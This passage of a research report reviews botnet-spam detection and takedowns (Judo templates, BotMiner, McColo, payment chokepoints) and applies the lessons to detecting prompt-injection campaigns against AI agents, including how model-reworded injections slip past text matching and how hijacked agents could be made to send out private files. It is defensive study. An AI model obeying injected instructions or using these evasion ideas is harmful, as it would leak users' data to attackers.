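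novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

It treated a novelty below 0.4 as evidence of copying. This threshold caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event. The AUC was 0.98 to 0.99.

These results favour the detector, because the instructions told the models to keep every name and number. When the researchers instead told one model to add three or four invented details, the detector caught 74% of its rewrites, down from 91%. Invented details raise an article's novelty. If two of an article's ten items are new, its novelty is 0.2. Adding four invented items makes six of 14 new, which raises the novelty to 0.43, past the threshold. Someone rewording an injection could likewise add invented names that the agent doesn't need to act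 on. A one-sentence injection may also contain only one or two names, too few for DSpin's kind of comparison to be reliable.

Rare phrases could be another substitute, since a model told only to rewrite a text leaves many of them in place. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, studied word sequences that each occurred in only one document of a collection. After a small model rewrote the documents, 60% of these sequences remained in court cases and 49% in biographies. This is compatible with the complete failure of shingles on the news articles, because a few distinctive phrases can identify a source even when the total overlap is far below a detector's threshold.

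However, when Lison and Anderson gave the model a list of the sequences to remove and repeated the process, about 99.8% of them disappeared. An attacker could make such a list by comparing the copies before sending them, much as The Best Spinner's users tested their articles with CopyScape. The method took less than a minute per document on average, using a single graphics processor. Names were among the hardest items to reword, and the instructions allowed the model to replace them with a placeholder, but an attacker can't do that to an address the agent has to use.

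Defenders might also be able to match messages by the habits of the model that reworded them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The output came to alternate between two similar sets of wordings, even when the researchers switched between models or prompts. A defender could try paraphrasing two suspicious messages repeatedly to see whether they end up with the same wordings. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it didn't test whether different rewordings of one instruction converge. An attacker can also paraphrase the original separately for each agent, so the copies never go through the repeated rounds that produce the pattern.

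The action an injection asks an agent to take is harder to remove. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) proposes labelling injections by the tool they target or the effect they seek, because many wordings can lead to the same action. McHugh, who works for the AI security company Preamble, intends the labels to help analysts group campaigns with no shared wording, but doesn't measure how well they do this. An action alone is also less distinctive than DSpin's unchangeable words. Two unrelated attackers who want agents to email out private files would get the same label unless it also recorded the destination.

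## Recovering the templates behind botnet spam

DSpin depended on researchers obtaining the software spammers used. Email researchers had tried a similar approach a few years earlier with botnets, networks of hijacked computers (bots) that send spam on someone else's behalf. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) described Judo, a system that ran captured bots, collected the mail they tried to send and worked out the template behind it within minutes.

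Spammers turned to botnets around 2004, after mail providers became good at blacklisting the individual servers that sent spam. Templates also helped them get past shared databases such as DCC, because each bot could compose its own variations of a message.

### How Storm varied its messages

The Storm botnet appeared in 2006, was one of the dominant sources of spam by 2007 and fell silent in September 2008. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated it with bots they controlled and explained how it worked in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* (2008). A Storm bot requested work and received templates, phrase lists and about 1,000 target addresses at a time. It filled in the template afresh for each address and sent an average of 152 messages a minute.

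Most of the variation came from two kinds of slot. A random-character slot produced a random string with a given length and character set, which was good enough for technical fields that nobody reads. A phrase-list slot picked a random entry from its list, so the result still made sense to a reader.

Pitsillidis and colleagues give an example of a spam template from February 2008. The subject line was a headline about the FBI and Facebook, chosen from a list. The body was another headline from the same list, followed by a link to a domain from a second list. Apart from the punctuation of the link, the body had no fixed text. If the lists had held 50 headlines and 20 domains, this template could have produced 50 × 50 × 20, or 50,000, different messages.

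The templates changed much less than the messages. Kreibich and colleagues, in *Spamcraft* (2009), collected 69,902 distinct templates from a 241-day Storm campaign advertising medicines, but the templates had only ten distinct bodies. Nearly all the other differences came from a number in a technical header. Nearly half of Storm's campaigns used a single template throughout, so a defender who worked out one template could recognise a great deal of mail. In another Storm campaign, nine templates produced almost 350 million messages.

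### How Judo worked out a template

Kreibich's team read Storm's templates directly from its control traffic, but they first had to decode the botnet's protocol, which took a lot of manual work. Judo needs only the finished messages. It runs bots in a contained environment that intercepts their mail, then turns the messages into a regular expression, a text pattern that ordinary mail filters can use.

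Take three harmless messages:

- Hello Anna, the spring concert starts at 7. Ticket code: k3f9
- Hello Ben, the spring concert starts at 7. Ticket code: x7q2
- Hello Anna, the spring concert starts at 7. Ticket code: p5m8

Judo first looks for stretches of at least six characters that appear in every message in the same order. Here it finds "Hello" with the space after it, and everything from the comma through the space before the code. That leaves two gaps, one for the name and one for the code.

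It then has to classify each gap as a phrase list or random characters. Any gap could be a list, but a pattern built from an incomplete list would miss messages. Judo therefore estimates how likely it is that an entry is still missing. Let m be the number of messages and f the share of them that contain the rarest entry seen so far. If the list had one more entry, at least as common as that one, the chance that it would not have appeared yet is at most

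(1 − f / (1 + f))^m

Judo accepts the words seen in the gap as a complete list only if this figure is below 1%. "Ben" appears in one of the three messages, so f is 1/3 and the result is 0.75³, or 42%, which means three messages are far too few. If "Anna" and "Ben" appeared equally often, 12 messages would be enough, with a result of 0.8%.

The ticket codes would never pass. If every code is new, the rarest one always has a share of 1/m, and the formula becomes (m / (m + 1))^m. This falls towards 37% as messages accumulate and never gets near 1%.

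When a gap fails the test, Judo tries splitting it at punctuation marks. This helps with web addresses, where a random prefix may come before a domain from a list. It treats whatever still fails as random characters and chooses the narrowest description that fits. After three messages, the pattern is:

Hello [letters], the spring concert starts at 7. Ticket code: [four letters or digits]

After 12 messages, "[letters]" becomes "Anna or Ben". A later message to Carla fits the fixed text but not the list, so Judo adds "Carla" to the list without starting again. Judo also replaces dates with a placeholder before it begins. Otherwise it would treat today's date as fixed text, and the pattern would stop working tomorrow.

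Bots often switch between templates without warning. Judo skips messages that match an existing pattern and collects the rest. It treats the first ten unmatched messages as coming from one new template, uses them to find similar messages, and typically builds a full pattern once it has 100. If two new templates started at the same time, it would mix them and produce a looser pattern.

### Long messages, short messages and live bots

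Pitsillidis and colleagues first tested Judo on 10,676 real Storm templates. For each template, they generated 1,000 messages to learn a pattern from and 4,000 more to test it on. Most templates produced messages that contained links and either advertised medicines or tried to infect more computers. The other 1,472 produced short messages without links that recommended buying a particular company's shares.

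| Messages used for learning | Spam with links: average share missed | Stock tips: average share missed | Stock templates with a usable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.21% | 99.8% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | 18.21% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 45.04% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 57.25% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 14.16% | 62.13% | 40.9% |

The stock tips were hard because they consisted entirely of large phrase lists. A list of 100 phrases needs about 460 messages to pass Judo's test for a complete list, even if every phrase is equally common. Until then, Judo treats the list as random characters, and a pattern made only of random characters would also match legitimate mail. Judo discards any pattern that has neither fixed text nor a complete list, which explains nearly all of the stock tips it missed. With 500 messages, for example, it had no usable pattern for 18.2% of the templates and missed 18.21%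 of the spam.

An injected instruction may be as short as a stock tip, and if it contains no link or address, it has as little fixed text. The defender may also have only a handful of copies to learn from, whereas Judo could get a thousand from a bot within minutes.

A more realistic test used live bots from four botnets. Judo learned from one bot and tried to recognise the mail of other bots in the same botnet. These are the shares of spam it missed when it had to classify each message immediately:

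| Botnet | Learning from 50 messages | From 100 | From 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.00% |
| Mega-D | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.92% |
| Gheg (worst of six runs) | 0.88% | 1.13% | 3.56% |
| Rustock | 0.99% | 1.03% | 1.49% |

Here, waiting for more messages made the results worse, because every message that arrived before the pattern was ready counted as missed. An earlier test, which used the same bot's mail for both learning and testing, gave similar miss rates for Mega-D, Pushdo, Rustock and Srizbi, ranging from 0.11% to 0.22% with 50 messages and from 0.54% to 1.21% with 500. The small difference between the two tests suggests that bots in one botnet were using the same few templates at about the same time.

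Holding back 500 messages at a time before classifying them helped Judo, which then missed no Xarvester or Mega-D spam at the two smaller learning sizes. Email providers can tolerate such a short delay, or can recheck mail that nobody has opened yet. But an AI agent may act on a web page as soon as it reads it, and a pattern found after that protects only the agents that visit later.

None of the patterns from the multi-bot test matched any of about a million legitimate emails, even though the patterns covered only the subject and body, without the other headers that would have made them stricter. The legitimate mail came from public collections, including mailing lists and the archives of the energy company Enron. Rustock patterns from the single-bot test did match some legitimate mail, up to 0.01% on average, and the worst stock-tip pattern, learned from ten messages, matched 0.4%.

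Judo's patterns are safe because they are specific, but this also makes them useless against any other botnet. They were quick to produce, though. One Gheg bot sent about 118 messages a minute and one Rustock bot about 194, so collecting 500 messages took three or four minutes, and the computation took ten seconds or less. A commercial filter at the researchers' university caught only 7.5% of a sample of Gheg's spam, which hid its links behind google.com addresses.

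### Keeping captured bots running safely

Judo's single-bot test used spam from Botlab, a project at the University of Washington. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team found the bots. They followed around 100,000 different links a day from the university's incoming spam, about 1% of which led to malicious software, and ran what they found. They analysed thousands of malicious programs, but the few that actively sent spam all belonged to seven botnets. Six of these sent 79% of the spam the university received over 50 days in March and April 2008, so a defender needed very few captured programs to observe the sources of most of the spam.

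Even a simple filter based on the captured bots' mail worked. One of the researchers installed a filter that looked for messages with exactly the same links as that mail, or with a header format that only one botnet used. In a week it removed 156 messages, 76% of the spam that had got past the existing filter, with no false positives. The test covered only one person's inbox, but it shows how much a defender gains from seeing what a botnet is currently sending.

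A template identifies the botnet that sent a message, but not the spammer behind it. Five of the botnets advertised the same online pharmacy, presumably because its promoters paid for all of them. Grouping messages by template would have split that campaign into at least five groups. The advertised pages were a better guide to the campaign, since nearly 80% of the university's spam led to 11 distinct pages whose content didn't change during the study.

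Some bots were difficult to run in containment. Several shut down if they detected a virtual machine, the simulated computer that researchers normally use for such work, so John and colleagues ran those bots on physical computers. Mega-D first sent a test email to its own mail server, and its controllers gave it no work until the email arrived. The researchers had to let that email through while diverting all other mail to a fake server.

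The researchers eventually stopped adding new bots. Blocking all traffic would have been safe, but the bots would have done nothing. Letting any traffic out became riskier as botnets encrypted their communications, because the researchers could no longer tell whether a message would harm someone. They concluded that a determined adversary could probably make this kind of research impossible to do safely.

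### Grouping spam by the structure of its links

Most mail providers had no captured bots to learn from. For *Spamming Botnets*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2008) built AutoRE, a system that started from ordinary incoming mail not labeled as spam or legitimate. They applied it to 5,382,460 messages sampled from Microsoft's Hotmail in November 2006, June 2007 and July 2007, after removing mail from already blacklisted senders.

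AutoRE extracts every link and groups the links by domain. It then looks for groups that many computers sent in a short burst, from at least 20 separate networks within five days. This helps it ignore the legitimate links that spammers add to their messages, since popular links appear all the time. Within each group, it finds pieces of text that the links share and describes the characters between those pieces, much as Judo does with whole messages.

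AutoRE's last step is to merge patterns that differ only in the domain and the length of the random parts. In one case, links on four domains had the same short path followed by a string of random letters. AutoRE replaced the four patterns with one that accepted any domain and 9 to 27 letters. To avoid patterns that match too much, it discards any that a random string has more than a 1 in 2⁹⁰ chance of matching.

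AutoRE identified 7,721 campaigns, with 580,466 spam messages sent from 340,050 internet addresses. Xie and colleagues checked the results against Hotmail users' own labels, which marked each sampled message as spam or legitimate. AutoRE wrongly flagged between 0.15% and 0.20% of legitimate messages. Judo's rate was much lower, but its task was easier because everything its bots sent was spam.

Patterns lasted longer when they ignored the domain. The June 2007 patterns tied to particular domains caught only 2,749 spam messages in the July sample, while the merged patterns, which ignored the domain, caught 43,778. But even merged patterns became less effective with age, and all the patterns from November 2006 together caught just five spam messages in July 2007.

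Grouping the emails by wording would have worked poorly. In about half of the campaigns, no two emails shared ten or more shingles, even though the pages they advertised were similar. The links changed less because the software that built them stayed the same. In July 2007, AutoRE merged 717 patterns into 39, and when only a few campaigns shared a merged pattern, they used almost entirely different computers. Xie and colleagues suspected that spammers were using the same few programs. If so, two campaigns with the same link structure could have different owners.

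A spammer could defeat AutoRE by registering a new domain for every message and using links with nothing after the domain name. Xie and colleagues expected this to be rare because of the cost. But Storm's medicine campaign used 557 domains in less than a year, and blacklists caught them an average of 18 minutes after first use. AutoRE also can't catch messages without links, which made up about a quarter of Hotmail's spam. Most of these were stock tips, which Judo also had trouble with.

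### The countermeasures Judo's designers expected

Pitsillidis and colleagues discussed three ways spammers might respond. The first was to make bots harder to run in containment, which they considered the weakest option because nothing fundamental distinguishes a monitored computer from an unmonitored one. John and colleagues were much less optimistic about this.

Spammers could also use a more complicated template language, such as one that shuffles the words after filling in the slots. This would defeat Judo's search for common text, and there is no practical way to learn templates in general if the language is sufficiently complex. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought that the need to persuade people would hold spammers back. A sales pitch has to be roughly grammatical and its link has to work, so scrambling the text would reduce sales. By then, template languages had barely changed in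 the roughly five years since they appeared.

The third option was to give every bot a template with unique features, so a pattern learned from one bot would fail on mail from the others. This would take little effort, and readers wouldn't notice. The researchers left the problem for future work.

Spammers certainly tested their templates against other defences. In 2008, Kreibich's team found a Storm template that went to only four addresses, all at large email providers, followed a few hours later by a modified version. They suspected that Storm's operators were testing it against the providers' filters. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues examined control servers from the Cutwail botnet that they obtained in August 2010. Cutwail still used templates, and each control server ran new ones through its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, so that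 the customer could adjust a template until it passed. Adaptive attackers had therefore automated this kind of testing by 2010, though it doesn't hide a template from someone who is running a captured bot.

### When the template is a prompt

A language model removes the trade-off that Pitsillidis and colleagues relied on, because its rewordings stay grammatical. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* (April 2025) describes a spam tool that uses such a model to advertise dubious marketing services through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. Its template is only a rough outline, which it sends to an OpenAI model with text from the target's website and an instruction to write a tailored message. The tool had successfully spammed at least 80,000 sites since September 2024. One of the researchers told The Hacker News, in *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025), that its operator had probably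 used more fixed text before then.

A defender who captures such a tool can run the prompt and collect as many sample messages as needed, just as Judo collected mail from bots. Turning the samples into a pattern is harder, as sentences A and C from the start of this report show. Both ask for the sales report to be sent to Maria, but Judo would find only "the sales" followed by "Friday" in both and would have to allow almost anything around them. The resulting pattern would also match any harmless message that mentioned the sales and then Friday. A third rewording could easily remove "the sales" as well.

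More samples wouldn't solve this. If every rewording is new, Judo's test for a complete list stays near 0.37, as it did for the ticket codes. A pattern loose enough to match all the rewordings would also match a lot of ordinary text.

Defenders could still use the samples to train a classifier, to measure how many rewordings an existing detector misses, or to check which names, addresses and requests survive in every version. In AkiraBot's case, SentinelLABS concluded that the advertised domains were the easiest thing to block. The operator rotated these domains, but its report lists only 34. If that list is close to complete, each domain was used for an average of more than 2,000 sites, while the wording was new every time.

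The generator may be harder to obtain than it was with botnets. Storm had to send its templates to thousands of hijacked computers, so researchers could recover them by controlling only a few. Someone who plants injections on web pages can do all the rewording on one private machine and publish only the results.

Captured tools contain other clues. Every version of AkiraBot used one of two OpenAI access keys and the same login for a service that hides internet addresses, which is how SentinelLABS linked versions with quite different names. OpenAI disabled the key involved. In SentinelLABS's 2025 conference talk *LABScon25 Replay*, two researchers described searching a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious software, for such keys and prompts. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal,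 an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had exposed a key by accident, so a key alone is weak evidence of malicious intent.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't need a key. If an attacker does use one, it stays in the tool and never appears in the text an agent reads. A company that sees only its own agents' inputs would therefore depend on the model provider, or on whoever captured the tool, to make the connection.

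## Grouping botnet machines by behaviour and taking down their servers

Spammers could change a template in minutes, but they found it harder to change how their machines behaved. All the bots in a botnet run the same program and take orders from one source, so they check in for orders in much the same way, and many carry out the same order at the same time. Defenders used these similarities to identify groups of infected machines on a network. They also tried to take down the servers that issued the orders, because the bots needed those orders to send spam.

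### What a control server does

In *Master of Puppets*, Saito and Stringhini (2015) analysed the control software of Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012. They obtained the software's source code through a takedown in 2010. A control server (or command-and-control server) sends the bots instructions, tracks which ones are active and collects reports on their work.

A new Cutwail bot contacted the server and received an identification number. The server then sent it a template and, by default, 1,000 target addresses. The bot reported the outcome of each message with one of 17 codes, such as "sent", "no such user" or "blacklisted". Each bot also checked public blacklists for its own internet address, and the server gave no work to bots known to be listed.

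Storm put another layer between its worker bots and its servers. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) explain in *Spamalytics* that the workers sent their requests through proxy bots, which were infected computers that could accept connections from outside. The proxies passed the requests on to a very small number of master servers. Workers used search keys calculated from the date to find proxies through a peer-to-peer network, in which computers contact each other directly. Blocking one proxy achieved little because the workers found another.

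### BotMiner: two groupings and a cross-check

Early botnet detectors often looked for many machines contacting the same server, or for the chat protocol that the first botnets used. Neither method worked on peer-to-peer botnets like Storm, which had no central server and didn't use that protocol. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that looks for machines that communicate in similar ways and also carry out similar malicious activity. It doesn't need a captured bot or a list of known servers.

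BotMiner starts with a log of connections from machines inside a network to machines outside it. The log records times, addresses and amounts of data but not the content. For each machine, BotMiner pools a day's connections to the same destination and takes four measurements:

- connections per hour
- packets (small units of data) per connection
- bytes per packet
- bytes per second

BotMiner divides the possible values of each of its four measurements into 13 ranges and counts how often the traffic falls into each range, which gives 52 numbers. It first groups the traffic roughly, using only the average and variance of each measurement, then splits those groups using all 52 numbers. The numbers don't include the destination's address, so two bots that connect to different servers can still end up in the same group.

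Separately, BotMiner checks whether machines are scanning other computers, trying to break into them, sending spam or downloading programs. It groups the machines by type of suspicious activity and sometimes by a detail such as which port (a numbered entry point on a computer) they scanned. It discards groups with only one machine.

The last step compares the two sets of groups. A machine h gets the score

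s(h) = Σ w(Aᵢ) w(Aⱼ) |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ| + Σ w(Aᵢ) |Aᵢ ∩ Cₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Cₖ|

The A's are the activity groups that contain h, the C's are the communication groups that contain it, and w weights each activity by how serious it is. The first sum covers pairs of activity groups of different types. Each fraction is the Jaccard overlap again, computed on sets of machines instead of sets of shingles.

Suppose machines 1 to 4 scan the same port, machines 2 to 4 send spam, and machines 2 to 5 have similar traffic. With all weights set to 1, machine 2 scores 0.75 for the overlap between scanning and spamming, 0.6 for scanning and traffic, and 0.75 for spamming and traffic, which adds up to 2.1. BotMiner keeps the machines whose score passes a threshold, then groups those that share activities and at least one traffic group.

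### How well it worked

Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007. Two other detectors had found no bots there, so the researchers counted every BotMiner alarm as false. On the worst day, BotMiner wrongly flagged nine of 871 machines, about 1%. The daily counts for all ten days add up to 37 false alarms out of 7,909, about 0.5%. BotMiner ignored traffic to a list of popular websites, and many of the false alarms came from machines that had downloaded programs from sites not on that list.

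To test detection, the researchers mixed traffic from one botnet at a time into one day of the campus recording.

| Botnet traffic | How the bots got orders | Bots | Bots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot (laboratory) | Chat server | 4 | 4 |
| Sdbot (laboratory) | Chat server | 4 | 4 |
| Spybot (laboratory) | Chat server | 4 | 3 |
| Real botnet recorded in 2004 | Chat server | 259 | 258 |
| Web botnet, regular contact (laboratory) | Web server | 4 | 4 |
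| Web botnet, random waits (laboratory) | Web server | 4 | 4 |
| Storm | Peer-to-peer | 13 | 13 |
| Nugache | Peer-to-peer | 82 | 82 |

BotMiner found 372 of the 374 bots. This is good evidence that bots communicate alike, but the experiment barely tests the cross-check on real botnets. The 2004 recording contained only control traffic, so the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have grouped its bots correctly by activity. The Storm and Nugache bots ran with spamming and some other functions turned off, and the researchers used separate runs to argue that their activity would have been easy to detect. These three botnets supplied 354 of the 374 bots.

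Encryption doesn't hide this similarity, because an outsider can still see the length of each message. *CoCoSpot*, published in 2013, describes a detector that uses the sequence of message lengths, along with the type of connection and differences in encoding. The detector recognised more than 88% of control connections from over 20 botnets, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Unlike BotMiner, it needed training on connections that researchers had already identified as control traffic.

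### What it would cost a botnet to behave differently

BotMiner detected Storm and Nugache even though both used peer-to-peer control. Each bot had different neighbours, but all the bots in a botnet exchanged traffic with their neighbours in the same pattern. BotMiner also detected the laboratory web botnet, whose bots waited a random time of up to ten minutes between contacts.

Gu and colleagues discussed stronger countermeasures without testing them. An operator could pad messages with random data, imitate ordinary users' traffic or send orders through a popular website that the detector ignores. Bots could wait several days between receiving an order and carrying it out, so that one day's log wouldn't contain both. A defender could search several days of logs together, but would get more false alarms. An operator could also give each bot a different task, so that BotMiner would have no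 group to find.

The researchers expected most of these changes to make a botnet less useful. Their example was a bot that sends one spam message a day to avoid notice. A working Storm bot could send more than 200,000 in that time, so few spammers would accept sending so few.

This drawback may not apply to someone who hijacks AI agents. A spam bot is valuable because it repeats an action many times, but an agent may only have to send one confidential file, so the attacker loses little if each agent acts slowly or on a different day. Ordinary agents also resemble each other more than ordinary office computers do, since thousands of them may run the same software and contact the same services. Similar traffic alone would therefore be weak evidence that someone had hijacked them.

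### What happened when McColo went offline

The shutdown of McColo in November 2008 was an unusually clear test of how much spam depended on a few servers. McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included botnet operators. The Washington Post showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November. This separated six major botnets from their control servers, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009).

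Estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of spam sources, measured a fall of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. It thought the lowest figures probably came from organisations that counted only spam that got past blacklists. Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support that explanation. Mail that the provider rejected because of blacklists fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole, which suggests that McColo's bots had been unusually easy to block. The provider had also rejected up to 900,000 messages a day to addresses that didn't exist, and that number fell to about 50,000.

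These changes affect how well a detector appears to work. A blacklist that worked well in October became less useful in late November, although nobody had changed it, because the botnets it was good at blocking had mostly stopped sending spam. A detector for injected instructions could likewise appear to improve or get worse when one large campaign starts or stops.

The bots were still infected. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, Spamhaus saw them start sending spam again within hours. Google (2009) reported that spam fell by 70% after the shutdown, then grew by 156% from that low point by January, to about 77% of its earlier level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) shows that spam was back to its earlier level by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown.

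Shutting down other hosting companies reduced spam for even less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered less than a month after the provider 3FN went offline, and two days after Real Host did. Defenders then targeted particular botnets, and in late 2009 and early 2010 they shut down or badly damaged Mega-D, Waledac, Mariposa and parts of Zeus. Spam still stayed fairly level in the first quarter of 2010. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

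### Generated domains and changing addresses

Botnet operators had also prepared for the loss of their servers. Srizbi, which sent an estimated 40% of the world's spam, lost its control servers when McColo went offline. Its roughly 500,000 bots contained a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produces a long list of random-looking domain names. Bots that couldn't reach their usual server tried these names one after another. The operator could run the same formula, register one of the names and wait for the bots to connect.

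Researchers at the security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the domain names first. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) describes how this kept the botnet down for weeks, until FireEye decided it could no longer afford the domains. The operator then registered some, and for about 13 hours around 100,000 bots could connect to new servers, most of them in Estonia. Some bots received a new Russian-language spam template, probably as a test, before someone disconnected the Estonian servers.

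Buying domain names costs a defender far more than it costs the operator. Suppose a formula produces 1,000 names a day and each costs $1 to register. A defender who buys all of them spends $365,000 a year, while the operator needs only one name on one day. Defenders do better if they can persuade the registries that manage domain names to block the whole list. Registering a few names can still be useful for research. In 2009, researchers did this to take control of the Torpig botnet for ten days and study it from the inside.

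Some operators used fast flux, which keeps the same domain name but points it to a constantly changing set of hijacked computers that pass visitors on to the real server. Blocking those computers' addresses has little effect because others soon replace them. Defenders can get the domain name suspended instead, but a botnet can also be built to switch to other domains. Krebs on Security (2014) described a new version of the Gameover Zeus botnet that normally used fast flux and, if that failed, switched to a list of domains that changed every week.

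BotMiner's traffic groups were designed to survive both techniques.

### Later takedowns, from Rustock to DanaBot

Rustock also depended on McColo, but it was running again within about two weeks of the shutdown. In March 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and, with the help of US marshals, seized Rustock's control servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft also arranged for registries to block domains that the bots might have tried next. Worldwide spam fell by about a third within days, and Rustock never recovered.

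Rustock's fall may have affected other criminals too. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011) reports that the control servers of Harnig, an apparently connected botnet, stopped responding soon afterwards. The article also shows that taking away domains isn't enough to clean up infected machines. In February 2010, a judge had let Microsoft cut off 277 domains used by the Waledac botnet, but researchers were still intercepting 80,000 to 150,000 requests that resembled messages from its bots.

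In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took down Emotet, a botnet that spread through email and installed other criminals' malware. They took over several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to servers they controlled. That April, German police used this access to send an update that removed Emotet from the computers. In November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, Emotet's operators began to rebuild it with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, whose infected machines downloaded a new copy of Emotet.

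The same thing happened more recently to DanaBot, malware that criminals used to steal data and install other programs. It was one of the targets of Operation Endgame, an international police operation coordinated by Europol, which took down about 300 servers and 650 domains in May 2025. DanaBot was largely inactive for six months, but in November 2025 the security company Zscaler found a new version with new control servers. Server seizures have interrupted large botnets for months at a time, but of these three only Rustock stayed down.

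### Feeding the server false information

Defenders could also leave a control server running and make it less useful. Saito and Stringhini built a program that imitated a Cutwail bot and tested it against their own copy of the control software. The server didn't check that a bot was using its own identification number, so the program could use a working bot's number and report that bot as blacklisted. An operator who believed such reports would abandon working bots and pay for new ones, while an operator who ignored them would keep using bots that really had stopped working.

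The imitations could also take work away from real bots. Cutwail removed addresses from its list as it handed them out, so 1,000 imitations requesting 1,000 addresses each would use up a list of a million. About 2,000 imitations sending constant requests overloaded the server, although a server in real use typically managed around 10,000 bots. The tests ran on a closed virtual network, and using this method against a criminal's server would require legal authority.

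To find such weaknesses, defenders have to understand how bots and servers communicate. Cho, Babić and colleagues (2010) automated part of that work in *Inference and Analysis of Formal Models of Botnet Command and Control Protocols*. Their method cut the time needed to reconstruct Mega-D's control protocol from days to hours and helped identify its weakest points.

### How few messages produced a sale

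Spammers could rebuild because a campaign only had to earn more than it cost. Kanich and colleagues measured how few buyers that took. They ran eight of Storm's proxy bots and changed the instructions passing through them so that the spam linked to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Customers couldn't pay on these copies, so the researchers counted the people who reached the purchase page.

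Over 26 days, the bots received instructions to send almost 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy. Only 28 recipients reached the purchase page, about one for every 12.4 million messages. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. Hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending their own advertisements. They estimated that they had observed about 1.5% of the botnet and that the whole pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day.

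Spam that tried to infect computers succeeded about 55 times as often as the pharmacy spam. About 122 million messages offered a fake electronic postcard or an April Fool's joke, and 541 recipients ran the program on the researchers' site, or one for every 226,000 messages.

All these figures come from three campaigns by one botnet in 2008, and the researchers warned against applying them elsewhere. They thought spam's profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers. An injection campaign may have a wider margin, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to valuable files doesn't need to persuade anyone to buy a product. The attacker might profit from a few hundred attempts, which would leave defenders with far fewer copies to compare.

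### Three banks behind most of the sales

If spammers can replace their bots and servers, defenders need to find something harder to replace. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the spam business from the email to the delivery of the goods. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped them by the sales organisation behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and software to see which banks took the money.

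A few companies supported a large share of the spam at every stage. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, and one Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers. A spammer who lost either could quickly find another. Banks were harder to replace because few were willing to handle such payments, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods.

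| What the spammer needed | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost of a replacement | Possible equivalent in an injection campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk | The address in the injected instruction |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month | The page with the instruction, or the server that collects stolen data |
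| Card payments | A small number of willing banks | Fees, a deposit and at least five days' wait | The account that receives money from an agent |

The researchers kept placing orders for four months. Many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to these banks. Defenders could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could open another account.

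The 95% figure assumes that every site run by the same sales organisation used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. It applies only to goods bought by card. Spam that promoted shares or spread malware didn't need these banks.

### What an injection campaign depends on

An injection campaign may have no control server to remove. The instruction is already in the text the agent reads, and the agent supplies the computing power and the access to files. Blocking a server could interrupt a campaign only if agents had to fetch further instructions from it or the attacker needed it to receive data.

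Taking action against hosts is also a weak defence. An attacker can put an instruction in a comment, review or shared document on someone else's site. If the site's owner deletes it, the attacker can post another copy elsewhere with almost no effort.

Payment accounts would be more useful if the attacker wants agents to buy something by card. The seller needs a merchant account, and many differently worded injections might lead to the same one. But an attacker who takes cryptocurrency can create a new payment address for each copy of the injection at no cost. Defenders would then have to look for where the payments are combined, such as an account at an exchange that converts them into ordinary currency.

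An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to receive it. Each copy of the instruction can name a different domain, but they may all forward to one server, much as a third of the links that Levchenko and colleagues visited redirected to another page. An attacker can also collect the data through a popular file-sharing or messaging service, which a company can't easily block. The service's operator may still be able to see that many agents are sending files to the same account.

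Defenders could adapt the test purchases to find these connections. They could let a decoy agent follow each suspicious instruction in a contained environment, give it a different fake login key each time, and watch who later tries to use the keys. If the same computer tried keys from 20 differently worded injections, that would be good evidence that one actor was behind them, or at least that one buyer had acquired the stolen data. The method works only if attackers use what they steal, and it may take weeks to produce a result.

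Decoy keys wouldn't help with an injection that makes shopping agents recommend a particular product, because nothing has to go back to the attacker. The shared dependency in that case is the product, as it was the advertised pharmacy pages for the botnets in the Botlab study. The seller isn't necessarily responsible, because a competitor could plant the same instructions to get the product banned.

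## Finding coordinated accounts on social platforms

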